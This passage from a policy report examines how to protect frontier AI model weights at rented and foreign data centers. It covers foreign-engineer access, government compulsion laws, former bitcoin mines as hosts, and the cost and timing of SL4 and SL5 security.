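The escorts often couldn't tell what the commands did. One contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour and required a security clearance, but listed technical skills as preferred, not required. The contractor's team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, told ProPublica that escorts would have "no idea" if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. He also argued that the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

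Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data and that it had an internal process for reviewing requests. No public evidence shows that any of the engineers spied. But a command that changes a firewall or installs an update could let someone else in later, so a lack of direct access to data isn't much protection.

The use of escorts came from rules for repairs in secure offices, which required the escort to be technically qualified. Microsoft's escorts often lacked that qualification. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with officials for Microsoft, recalled that hiring enough Americans to do the work directly would have made the move to the cloud too expensive. A neocloud that wants engineers available overnight has a similar reason to use staff in other time zones.

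Within days, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a two-week review (The Japan Times, 2025). In August, the Defense Department opened an investigation and sent Microsoft a letter documenting a "breach of trust" (ProPublica). Microsoft maintained that it had told the government about the escorts, but the security plan it submitted in 2025 mentioned neither its operations in China nor foreign engineers (ProPublica). A customer would not learn about either from a certificate based on such a plan.

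The department's new rules came out in September. Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025) reports three main changes:

- Only staff from "non-adversarial countries" may work on the department's cloud systems.
- Escorts must be technically qualified in the system they are giving access to.
- Logs must identify the escort, the person escorted and their country of origin, and record every command and changed setting.

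These rules are looser than Hegseth's public position that foreign engineers from any country should never have access. In December, Congress put a ban into law for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. ProPublica describes a ban on people *based in* those countries, while GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes a ban on their *citizens*, even with a US supervisor. Under ProPublica's reading, a Chinese citizen who lives in Texas could still do the work. An AI company that copies the rule into a contract should specify which version it means. A ban by citizenship could conflict with US employment law where no government contract requires it.

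The SL5 draft also relies on escorts, so it could repeat Microsoft's mistake. Even a highly vetted escort can't protect a server from a hardware maker's engineer if the escort doesn't understand firmware. The draft's requirement for tested and signed code in weight enclaves is a better safeguard, because specialists can examine a change before anyone runs it.

### Which governments can compel a provider

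A government can compel a company through the people or assets it has in that government's country, or through its need to do business there. It therefore matters where the parent company is based, where the servers are, and where anyone who can log in to them is located.

#### The CLOUD Act

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 settled a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. It requires cloud providers under US jurisdiction to comply with valid legal orders, such as search warrants, for data in their "possession, custody, or control", whichever country the data is in. A provider can challenge some orders that conflict with foreign law.

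The act doesn't require a provider to decrypt data it has no key for, so checkpoints that the tenant encrypted before writing them stay unreadable. It is also unclear how much "control" a provider has over data on bare-metal servers that only the tenant can log in to.

For an American AI company, the act changes little, since a US court could order the company itself to produce the weights. It matters more to a European developer that rents from CoreWeave in Norway, because CoreWeave has to obey US courts even though the developer's files are in Europe.

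#### Britain's Investigatory Powers Act

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 can require more active help. The intelligence services can get a warrant for "equipment interference", the legal term for government hacking, if a minister and an independent judicial commissioner both approve it. The act's definition of a telecommunications operator is broad enough to include many cloud services. An operator must take reasonable steps to help carry out the warrant and generally can't tell the customer about it.

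This is a bigger problem for a tenant than an order for stored files. If an engineer can change a server's firmware, the government could in principle order them to, and encrypted storage wouldn't protect the weights while the model is running.

If the British government wanted Nscale's help with Anthropic's servers in West Virginia, Nscale would face conflicting laws. US law generally forbids providers to give customers' files directly to a foreign government. An agreement between the two countries under the CLOUD Act makes exceptions, but it doesn't let Britain target Americans. Such a request is very unlikely because the two governments' intelligence agencies cooperate closely.

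Nscale could reduce the remaining risk by giving only its US staff administrative access to the site. An order to engineers in London would then achieve little, because they couldn't log in. The parent company could still try to replace the US managers, which is the kind of pressure a proxy agreement is designed to prevent.

Chinese law makes government requests much harder to refuse. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center told ProPublica that any Chinese citizen or company would struggle to "meaningfully resist a direct request" from the security forces. An honest engineer in China could therefore pose as great a risk as one recruited as a spy.

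### When the host state is the attacker

Weights are much harder to protect from the host state than from a foreign one. RAND warns of this in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power domestically, but it doesn't name any.

A foreign agency has to find a technician who will take a bribe, and the technician may report the offer. The host state's agency can order the technician to cooperate and threaten prison for telling anyone. It can also send inspectors in openly, get building plans from the planning office and tap cables with the telephone company's help. If the guards resist, the police they would normally call will support the agency.

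RAND's feasibility scores therefore don't apply to the host state. Its experts gave even a top-priority state operation only a 20 to 40 percent chance of a successful military takeover, but a host government can seize a data center on its own territory without an invasion. Anyone who claims that a site abroad meets SL4 should say whether the claim covers attacks by the host state.

An AI company that runs the site itself still faces this problem. If OpenAI operates the machines in Abu Dhabi, G42's technicians no longer need routine access, but the building and the staff remain under Emirati law. The Emirates have strong reasons not to steal from OpenAI, since they want more American chips and the United States could stop exporting them. The threat of losing those chips may deter theft, but it isn't a security measure, and its effect may weaken if a model becomes valuable enough.

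RAND's warning, if taken literally, could also apply to many democracies, including Britain and the United States, whose agencies can hack or search within their own borders. Independent judges and a free press make abuse harder there, and a close ally would have more to lose if it were caught. When an American company trains at home, the host state is its own government, which can openly use courts and regulation. The five security levels do little to help judge the risk from that government.

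Location also matters because the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues aims to protect a model's integrity and availability as well as its secrecy. A host government that can't read the weights can still cut the power, seize the machines or block staff from entering.

### What encryption can fix

The table below separates concerns that a tenant can reduce with encryption and access rules from those that require a change of owner, staff or country. This division is inferred from the routes described above.

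| Concern | What encryption and access rules can do | What would remove the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| A director sees a tenant's plans | Keep the details out of board papers | A board without that investor |
| A lender seizes the servers | Make the stored checkpoints unreadable | A contract that lets the tenant remove or destroy its drives first |
| A new owner replaces the security staff | Very little | A different owner, or a proxy board |
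| An engineer abroad reads stored files | Stop it, if the tenant alone holds the keys | Little risk remains |
| An engineer abroad changes firmware | Limit and record the changes | Local staff and no remote access |
| A government orders the provider to hand over files | Leave only encrypted files to hand over | Little risk remains |
| A government orders staff to alter running servers | Reduce the number of staff who can | Staff and a parent company outside its reach |
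| The host state enters the building | Protect switched-off drives, but not running GPUs | A different country |

The worst cases involve machines that are running, where encryption helps least. But a training cluster doesn't need to be near customers, so an AI company can train in a country it trusts and put only less sensitive models elsewhere. The main obstacle is finding enough electricity at home.

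### What a provider would have to show at SL4 and SL5

RAND calls for careful vetting of investors at SL4, and that vetting should also cover the cloud provider's investors. The provider would have to disclose anyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, can appoint a director, or holds debt that could convert into shares or entitle them to the servers. It would have to report changes before they take effect, and the AI company would need the right to leave with its drives if it objects. Nscale, for example, would have had to report its March funding round in advance.

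The provider would also have to list every account that can change the cluster, with the location and employer of the person using it. The Defense Department's September rules are a good starting point for the logs, but a stricter rule barring anyone outside the site's country from administering machines that hold the weights would suit SL4 better. The tenant should check login records to verify this, because a written description can omit the most important part, as Microsoft's security plan did. Finally, the provider would need a legal analysis of which governments could compel its staff or parent company, and what those people could do.

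At SL5, the provider would need a government review at least as thorough as the FOCI process. Its own disclosures aren't enough, because a capable state can hide its involvement behind a fund or a supplier. A foreign-owned provider would probably also need a proxy board, and its parent company should have no technical access. The draft's isolated network would help by preventing anyone from administering it over an outside connection. But that network can link distant offices, so the AI company would have to make sure none is in a country it doesn't trust.

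A provider with a site abroad can't show that the weights there would be safe from a determined host state. A treaty or other agreement between the two governments could discourage interference, but the host could still break it. For a model that needs SL5, the AI company should train in its home country, even if a foreign site could open sooner.

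## Former cryptocurrency mines as hosts for frontier training

An AI company that wants to train in the United States needs electricity, and much of what is quickly available there belongs to companies that used it to mine bitcoin. Miners run specialized machines that make trillions of guesses a second at a numerical puzzle, and they earn new coins when a guess is right. The machines need a lot of power and little else, so miners chose sites with cheap power and spent little on buildings. Several now lease their sites to neoclouds and AI companies.

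### Why miners had what AI companies needed

A large new electricity user may have to wait for transmission lines, substations or even a power plant. TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner turned landlord, should start receiving the first 500 megawatts at its Muskie site in Kentucky in 2028, according to Griffin (2026), *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. The next 500 depend on a gas plant that is due in 2031 and still needs regulators' approval, although TeraWulf hopes to get part of that power in 2029.

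An existing grid connection avoids most of this wait. Anthropic's future campus in Hawesville, also in Kentucky, is on the site of a closed aluminum smelter, not a former mine. The smelter had reportedly used about 480 megawatts around the clock, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*, and its transmission lines were still there when TeraWulf bought it. But in a filing with Kentucky officials, TeraWulf notes that the utility can cut off the data center before its rural customers in a grid emergency. This matters at SL5, which also covers a model's availability.

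Rent is also steadier than mining income, which depends on the price of bitcoin. Core Scientific, once mainly a miner, made 92 percent of its revenue from leasing data center space and power in the third quarter of 2026, up from 18 percent a year earlier (Ehsan 2026, *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining*). The company plans to stop mining by the end of the year.

### Who rents from them

Core Scientific now collects rent on 485 megawatts, all of it from CoreWeave. CoreWeave had about 1.5 gigawatts of active power in mid-2026, so Core Scientific's five campuses probably supply between a quarter and a third of it. This makes former mines important to the frontier training that OpenAI buys from CoreWeave. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that CoreWeave's cluster at Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, was meant for OpenAI. For most other buildings, the end user isn't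 public.

The table lists the main leases of four former or current miners. Some figures count only the power that reaches the servers and others count power for the whole site, so they aren't strictly comparable.

| Landlord and site | Power | Direct tenant | Known or likely end user | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific, five campuses | 485 MW, of 590 MW signed | CoreWeave | OpenAI at Denton; otherwise unnamed | Mix of converted and new |
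| Core Scientific, five sites | About 530 MW, starting in 2027 | AMD | Unknown | Unclear |
| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner, New York | Two 168 MW buildings due by March 2027, besides one already open | Fluidstack | Unnamed | New, on a mining campus |
| TeraWulf, Hawesville, Kentucky | 401 MW, from late 2027 | Anthropic | Anthropic | New, on a smelter site |
| Cipher, Barber Lake, Texas | 168 MW in the original lease | Fluidstack | Unnamed | New |
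| Cipher, Black Pearl, Texas | 300 MW | Amazon | Amazon or its customers | First half planned as a refit |
| IREN, Childress, Texas | First "Horizon" building open | Microsoft | Microsoft or its customers | New, on a mining campus |

Core Scientific (2026) says the AMD agreements last 15 years. AMD makes chips and doesn't train frontier models, so someone else may use much of that capacity. Cipher also has a 100-megawatt lease with a tenant that BitcoinMiningStock's *Cipher Digital Inc. Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call* identifies only as "investment-grade".

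Fluidstack's customers at the sites in the table are unknown, but Anthropic may be one of them. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion program to build data centers with Fluidstack in Texas and New York, the two states where Fluidstack leases those sites. The announcement didn't name the buildings, so it doesn't confirm this.

### Refitted halls and new buildings

"Former bitcoin mine" can mean two very different things. One is a refit, in which the owner replaces the mining machines in an existing hall with AI servers. Cipher planned to start this way for Amazon, reusing a 150-megawatt air-cooled facility because doing so was fast, according to StatementDog's *Cipher Mining Inc (CIFR) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language record of Cipher's earnings call. IREN has also replaced mining machines with GPUs in existing halls in British Columbia.

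In the other kind of project, only the land and the power connection remain from mining. TeraWulf (2025) called CB-5, one of its buildings for Fluidstack at Lake Mariner, "a new purpose-built data center building". A tenant can ask for thicker walls or better doors in such a building before construction. The security case starts from the building's plans, as on any other site, but the campus still has the miner's location, fences, neighbors and staff.

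Sharing a campus with other tenants can itself matter for security. Core42, a subsidiary of Abu Dhabi's G42, signed leases at Lake Mariner in December 2024, so its staff and contractors may have ordinary reasons to be near Fluidstack's buildings. A lab training there should know who the other tenants are, though Core42's presence is not evidence of wrongdoing.

### From an open shed to a sealed room

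Many mining halls are light steel sheds or converted shipping containers. Fans pull outside air in through one wall, past shelves of machines, and out through another. A few technicians can look after thousands of machines. The machines hold almost no secrets, so a miner that loses one loses only some hardware and a little income.

An AI data hall usually has solid walls, and its cooling can work with the room closed. In a typical liquid system, coolant absorbs heat at the racks and is pumped outside, where fans remove the heat before it returns (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The next table compares common practice for both kinds of hall with the SL5 draft, though individual sites vary.

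| Feature | Typical mining hall | AI data hall | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Light shed or containers with large openings | Closed building | Continuous barrier with soundproofing |
| Cooling | Outside air | Mostly liquid in a closed loop | No duct or pipe may break the barrier |
| Radio emissions | Unshielded | Usually unshielded | Shielded zone and racks; no wireless devices |
| Entry | Fence and locks | Guards, badges and cages | Mantraps with sensors; at least two vetted people present |
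| Staff on site | Very few | Dozens | Dozens, with intensive vetting |

Cooling makes the biggest difference to shielding. If a hall uses 10 megawatts and the air warms by 15 degrees Celsius as it passes through, the fans have to move about 550 cubic meters of air a second. At a moderate 2.5 meters per second, that requires about 220 square meters of openings for the intake and the same again for the exhaust. Water that warms by 10 degrees can carry away the same heat through a pipe about 40 centimeters across, with a second pipe for the return.

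Radio waves pass easily through openings wider than about half their wavelength. A 10-gigahertz signal has a wavelength of 3 centimeters, so a shield that blocks signals up to that frequency needs every gap to be narrower than 1.5 centimeters. Builders can cover vents with deep metal honeycomb, but covering 440 square meters of wall this way would slow the airflow and create many joints that could leak radio signals. Sealing the shield around two metal pipes is much easier. Liquid-cooled servers still release some heat into the air, but coils inside the room can remove it without letting outside air in.

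A shielded hall at frontier scale therefore almost has to be liquid-cooled. This rules out using an ordinary mining hall as it stands, but the site could still be used.

### What can be added later

Most of the physical measures at SL3 are practical in either kind of building. A landlord can add guards, cameras, a second locked barrier and regular sweeps within months, and the tenant can search people as they leave. A hardware limit on outgoing data can also be installed in a former mining hall.

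SL4 is harder to reach in a refitted mine. A mining shed may have only thin outside walls, which RAND rules out near the weights, so the owner would have to build a room with sturdier walls inside it.

For SL5, timing matters more than the age of the building, which gives a converted mine one advantage over a working data center. Its hall is empty after the mining machines are removed and before the GPUs are installed, so builders could put up a freestanding shielded room with its own floor and ceiling. Core Scientific and its peers are emptying halls now, so some of these opportunities will pass within a year or two.

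The chance to include radio shielding in the original design at Hawesville may already be passing. Griffin reports that in early November the engineering and drawings were about 90 percent complete and due to be finished by December 1, and that crews had started on the pilings. Neither TeraWulf nor Anthropic has said publicly whether the design includes shielding. If it doesn't, adding it would now mean revising finished drawings.

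Large tenants can get designs changed late, but doing so can delay construction. According to Prior, a change requested by IREN's customer and delays from suppliers pushed back IREN's next block of capacity from year-end to as late as February. The nature of the change isn't public, and a shielded enclosure would probably take far longer.

Miners chose their sites for the power supply, and a retrofit can't change the location. A remote site has fewer passersby, but the police may be too far away to meet the draft's time limits for responding to an alarm, in which case the site would need its own response team.

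Thiergart and colleagues do allow for a somewhat lighter design. How much of ICD 705 applies depends on whether the aim is only to prevent theft of weights and keys or also to prevent sabotage and theft of research methods. In a machine hall where nobody discusses research, a lab could reasonably spend less on soundproofing and more on shielding.

### Landlord, neocloud and AI company

When OpenAI uses a CoreWeave cluster in a Core Scientific building, Core Scientific is the landlord and CoreWeave is the cloud provider. Nanos and colleagues reported in 2025 that CoreWeave directly employed all of its data center technicians, trained them and gave them shares. CoreWeave also checks that each server's firmware is genuine before scheduling work on it.

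CoreWeave agreed in 2025 to buy Core Scientific, which would have put building access and the servers under one company. Structure Research's *Core Scientific reports 3Q25 results* (2025) records that the deal was off by November. The companies have stayed separate, so CoreWeave still has to carry a tenant's security demands from the tenant's contract into its lease with Core Scientific.

If a coolant pipe bursts at night, the landlord's technician needs to enter the machine hall immediately, and a commercial lease normally allows this. The AI company's agreement with the neocloud might require an escort, but the landlord isn't a party to that agreement, and the AI company may have no contract with the technician's employer. A bribed technician could also cause a leak to get into the hall.

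A three-way agreement would close this gap. Property lawyers already use something similar, in which a landlord promises to honor a subtenant's rights if the company in the middle defaults. An AI company could ask for such an agreement and add security terms:

- The landlord's staff enter the hall only with an escort whom the AI company has approved.
- The landlord reports door alarms directly to the AI company as well as to the neocloud.
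- The AI company can inspect the building without asking the neocloud first.
- If the neocloud fails, the AI company can remove or destroy its drives before anyone else takes possession.

Guarantors can make the chain longer. At Barber Lake, Google backs $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations to Cipher and receives warrants for about 5.4 percent of Cipher, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Cipher Digital Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025) puts Google's guarantee for Fluidstack's leases with TeraWulf at $3.2 billion.

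At Hawesville, Google supports Anthropic's lease directly. Griffin reports that if Anthropic defaults after the lease begins, the remedy is either a payment that reduces TeraWulf's debt or a mandatory takeover of the lease. A takeover could put Google, a competitor, in charge of a building that still contains Anthropic's drives, though any checkpoints Anthropic had encrypted would stay unreadable. Google's support ends if Anthropic earns high enough credit ratings.

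Hawesville has a simpler chain than the other sites because Anthropic leases from TeraWulf with no neocloud in between. TeraWulf expects to have about 95 full-time employees there, while Anthropic pays for the roughly $10 billion of computing equipment and has its own employees on site. This sounds like a lab-run site, but neither company has published who controls physical access. A round-the-clock guard post takes five employees, so TeraWulf's 95 could fill only 19 posts even if every electrician and cooling technician stood guard. Anthropic would probably need to hire the guards itself or bring in a security firm, which RAND prefers at SL3 anyway.

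### Past security concerns at mining sites

The clearest official action against a mine concerned its proximity to a nuclear missile base. On May 13, 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne Partners, a company majority-owned by Chinese nationals, to sell its mine in Cheyenne, Wyoming. The site was within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base. MineOne had 90 days to remove its equipment and 120 days to sell.

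The order cited the location and foreign-made equipment "potentially capable of facilitating surveillance and espionage activities". It contained no claim that MineOne had spied on anyone. In 2023, the New York Times had reported that Microsoft, which has a nearby data center serving the Pentagon, alerted the government to the mine in 2022. Microsoft said it had seen no direct sign of malicious activity.

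The order matters to an AI company mainly because of the equipment. Most mining machines come from Chinese makers, above all Bitmain. In 2017 a researcher showed that Bitmain's firmware regularly contacted a company server that could make a machine stop mining. Bitmain described this as an unfinished anti-theft feature and issued new firmware. In November 2025 Bloomberg reported that US officials had investigated whether Bitmain's machines could be used for spying or to sabotage the power grid. Bitmain denied that it could control the machines from China, and no US agency has published evidence of spying through them.

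A refit removes the mining machines from the hall, but mining may continue next door. Leasing made up 83 percent of TeraWulf's revenue in the third quarter, and the rest presumably came largely from mining. A lab that trains beside a working mine should insist on separate networks, technicians and power equipment, since a compromised machine on a shared supply might pick up some of the power fluctuations that side-channel attacks use. Making the mining machines' removal a condition of the lease would be simpler.

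Mining sites have also suffered ordinary theft. In late 2017 and early 2018, burglars stole about 600 mining computers from data centers in Iceland, and the suspects police arrested included a security guard. The thieves wanted the hardware, but the same access would have let them take drives.

No theft of model weights or other serious breach at a former mining site is publicly known, but the record is short. Fluidstack's first lease at Lake Mariner began in July 2026, and Cipher collected its first rent from an AI data center in the third quarter, as NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026) reports.

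## What reaching SL4 and SL5 would cost and how long it would take

Nobody has published a full budget for a data center that meets SL4 or SL5. The closest is Nevo's proposal for a national sprint, published by IFP, which puts the cost of full-scale SL5 sites at "tens of billions" without a breakdown. An ordinary one-gigawatt AI data center costs nearly $40 billion, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), so security could account for most of Nevo's figure or very little of it.

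### A rough price

Figures for ordinary data centers give a sense of scale. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's guide *Financing the Data Center Boom* puts the cost of a building's shell at about $8 million to $14 million per megawatt. At a one-gigawatt site costing $40 billion, that leaves $26 billion to $32 billion for chips and other equipment. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates from a financial model that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its value.

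The table applies these figures to a one-gigawatt site. Several rows rest on assumptions chosen only to show the scale.

| Extra cost | Rough size | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 705 construction and radio shielding | $4–7 billion | Assumes the shell costs half as much again; no public price exists for a shielded hall this size |
| More computing, to make up for slower protected chips | $3.4–4.2 billion | The 13 percent slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured on eight GPUs |
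| Opening a year late | Over $5 billion | Carnegie Endowment's estimate, multiplied by ten |
| 300 vetted guards, technicians and security engineers | $90 million a year | Assumes $300,000 per person; no public figure |
| Slower research | Unknown | No public measurement |

The first three rows total about $12 to $16 billion, or 30 to 40 percent of the price of the site. The shielding estimate could be badly wrong, but a company with compute contracts as large as Anthropic's could afford even double the amount.

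Staff cost little by comparison, but they are hard to find. Quartz (2026) reports that the US construction industry was short about 439,000 workers in November 2025, and that one data center campus would need 4,000 to 5,000 builders at a time, when the same developer's largest crews had once been 750. No company could vet that many people as thoroughly as it vets the custodians of its weights. A company could more realistically use a small vetted crew for the shield, the alarms and the cable routes, and inspect everyone else's work.

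The last row may matter most to an AI company. If working inside an isolated network made research 20 percent slower, a company would need about 15 months to do a year's work, and a leading lab could lose its lead. The 20 percent figure is hypothetical. Anthropic may have a better estimate from its prototype of high-security workflows, but it hasn't published one.

### The 2028 or 2029 target

The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. It wants a company to be able to switch to SL5 in six months, or three to six months according to its website. These are the group's own goals, not forecasts based on a construction schedule.

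These timelines are tight. To have SL5 running by the end of 2029, a company that needs six months to switch would have to decide by the middle of that year, with the building, chips and vetted staff already in place. The building is feasible if power is available, since Hawesville should take only about a year from finished drawings to opening. Getting the chips in time is harder. Assuming a new accelerator takes three years from early design to volume delivery, the security features for a chip that arrives in mid-2029 should have been in the design by mid-2026.

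The target may also be too late for the models that most need protection. Thiergart and colleagues say the main use of SL5 is to protect a lab that is close to fully automating AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. Anthropic considers something similar plausible as soon as early 2027.

### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo proposes that the White House coordinate a national effort over two to three years. Like the Task Force, he wants the country to have the option of SL5 without requiring anyone to use it immediately. The part of the plan that deals with buildings has three stages:

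1. The Defense and Energy Departments and CAISI study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, including whether existing government or commercial sites could be converted.
2. One of the two departments builds small pilot sites that can run models but not pretrain them. They would test individual SL5 measures and train staff. They could also serve as emergency shelters for a model that turns out to be dangerous after training.
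3. The government and industry build full-scale sites, which the government owns and private partners help operate, much as they do at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

The stages run one after another, so if the study took six months, the pilots a year and construction two years, the first full-scale site would open after three and a half years. The sprint could therefore finish its research on time before any site was ready for training a frontier model.

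The other parts of the plan could help rented sites sooner. Nevo wants the government to release some of its anti-tampering technology, which it has previously declined to share. He also wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to test strategically important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. No commercial tester can imitate a state attacker as well as these agencies can.

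Nevo argues for public funding on the grounds that an AI company bears only part of the harm from a theft and falls behind if it alone pays for strong security. Neoclouds face the same competitive disadvantage, since a provider that adds a year of construction for security can lose the contract to one that doesn't.

### What the US government has started

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centers for military and intelligence work. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes the plan as requiring these centers to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which sounds close to SL5. Breaking Defense reports that the plan also gave the Defense Department the lead on technical standards for such sites.

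The first published result is a draft that NIST released in July 2026, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which analyzes threats and gaps in security. Comments closed on September 25. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft carries out the Action Plan's call for standards, but its recommendations are basic. A builder couldn't use them as a specification for SL4.

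The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) went further in June, giving officials 90 days to write a roadmap for government computing, which "should include" AI facilities with high security requirements if Congress provides the money. It also gave agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. These may include help with vetting staff and securing data centers, which an AI company can't fully buy for itself. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) listed the partnership program as due by October. Neither the roadmap nor a partnership covering a neocloud appears to be public, although either could be classified.

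The government is also offering federal land for private data centers:

- At Paducah, Kentucky, a developer plans a campus on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, reports the cost in the headline. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) expects about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.
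- At Savannah River, South Carolina, the government chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data center with two gigawatts of its own power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).
- At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the Energy Department asked for private proposals and then stopped accepting them, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

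A site on federal land may have guarded surroundings and a large power supply, but those don't make its data center SL5, and there is no publicly known requirement that any of the three meet that level. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found selected sites and draft documents but no completed data centers as of August 27. The Savannah River lease was not yet final.

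*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the federal government should treat the labs' security as a national security duty rather than a private business decision. Under the June memorandum, companies can still decline to take part.

### What other dangerous industries suggest

A law could make every AI company pay for strong security, so that none falls behind by doing so. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared how such rules have worked in the US for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, health records, the power grid and other sectors. They also interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the security industry, few of whom were current lab employees.

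They then compared four options for AI. Government-enforced standards were the only option they rated high on security, and the only one they expected to defend against states. This option would also burden the industry most. Approval for federal use and an industry-run certificate ranked in the middle, and voluntary cooperation ranked last on security. They rated burdens from low to high instead of in dollars, so the comparison doesn't fill the gaps in the cost table.

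The case studies suggest that creating an effective legal regime could take longer than building a data center. After a large blackout in 1965, the electricity industry ran a voluntary scheme that some companies didn't fully follow. Congress made standards enforceable in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout. Legal regimes can also weaken over time. The chemical program's legal authority expired in 2023, and reviewers had found that its cybersecurity guidance had gone more than a decade without an update. The office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while data breaches increased.

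Mitch and colleagues couldn't determine which regime produced the best security, because the companies involved publish little about their performance. Their three proposed regimes apply to AI developers, so they would affect a neocloud only through its contracts unless lawmakers covered hosts directly.

### Are neoclouds badly placed to build secure sites?

Critics can argue that neoclouds' staffing, debt and schedules make these levels hard to reach. A provider that struggles to patch its drivers is unlikely to have the 100 or so security staff that RAND wants at SL4. Delay is expensive for an indebted company like Nscale. At the Carnegie Endowment's rate, each month costs a 100-megawatt site more than $40 million. A neocloud that wins customers by opening quickly also has little time to redesign a hall around a shield.

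Data center operators also have no agreed specification to build to. The Foundation for American Innovation found that they have to either treat AI clusters like ordinary ones or improvise their own controls. A lender has no reason to finance improvised controls that the next tenant may not want.

Neoclouds are putting up new buildings, often for one customer each. A single tenant can choose the walls, doors and network before construction starts, and no other customers have to follow its rules. Hyperscalers have far larger security teams, but many of their existing halls are full of running machines and serve thousands of customers.

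Anthropic's program with Fluidstack is the best example. Anthropic described the sites as custom built for it, and Fluidstack's security chief contributed to the SL5 draft and knows its requirements. But neither company has published the buildings' security specifications, and critics worry about Fluidstack's speed, which Anthropic gave as its reason for choosing the company.

Much of the criticism of neoclouds is about how they run data centers, while their advantages are in building them. An AI company could use those advantages by hiring the guards and administrators itself and committing early to pay for the extra construction. That would largely solve the staffing and debt problems. To solve the schedule problem too, the company would have to ask for the shield before the architects finished their drawings.

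### Three routes

| Route | Who pays | Steps that nobody can hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade a rented site | The neocloud at first, then the AI company through its rent | Emptying the halls; waiting for better chips |
| Commission a dedicated building | The landlord and its lenders at first, then the AI company over a long lease | Getting power; designing the shield before construction; waiting for better chips |
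| Keep only the most sensitive models at a lab-run site | The AI company, possibly with government help | Vetting its own staff; designing the shield; waiting for better chips |

Upgrading a rented site is the fastest way to get better guards, separate storage and a limit on outgoing data. It is a poor way to reach SL5, because the provider would first have to clear the hall. Closing a 100-megawatt site for a year might cost about as much as opening it a year late. Replacing the chips early would cost even more, since most of the money in an AI data center goes into equipment. But AI chips lose value quickly, so a provider could wait and do the construction when it was going to replace them anyway. It would first need a long commitment from the tenant, which Anthropic's cancelable contract with SpaceX doesn't provide.

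In a dedicated building, the tenant can spread the cost of shielding over the lease. Hawesville is one example, though nobody has said that it will be shielded. If shielding raised the cost of its 401-megawatt shell by half, it would add $1.6 billion to $2.8 billion. Repaying that over the 20-year lease at 8 percent interest would cost about $160 million to $290 million a year. Anthropic's lease is reportedly worth $19 billion, or $950 million a year, so its rent would rise by roughly 17 to 30 percent. These figures exclude the chips and their extra security. The landlord would probably also want a guarantee, since few later tenants would pay extra for a shielded hall.

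A small site run by the AI company itself looks much cheaper. At $40 million per megawatt, a 100-megawatt site would cost about $4 billion before any extra security. The company would also need to vet far fewer people, and it could start vetting them now, before it has a building. It could lease the building shell from a neocloud, as long as its own staff ran the machines and controlled who could enter.

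But a site that small may not be able to train the model it is meant to protect. Under the SL5 draft, a frontier run that needs a gigawatt can't be split between a secure site and ordinary ones. The company could pretrain the model on a rented cluster and move it to the secure site for the later stages, when it might acquire its most dangerous skills. A thief who had copied the pretrained weights would lack what the model gained in those stages but would still have the most expensive part of the work. If a model needs SL5 from the first day of training, the lab-run site has to be large enough for the whole run, and most of the savings disappear.
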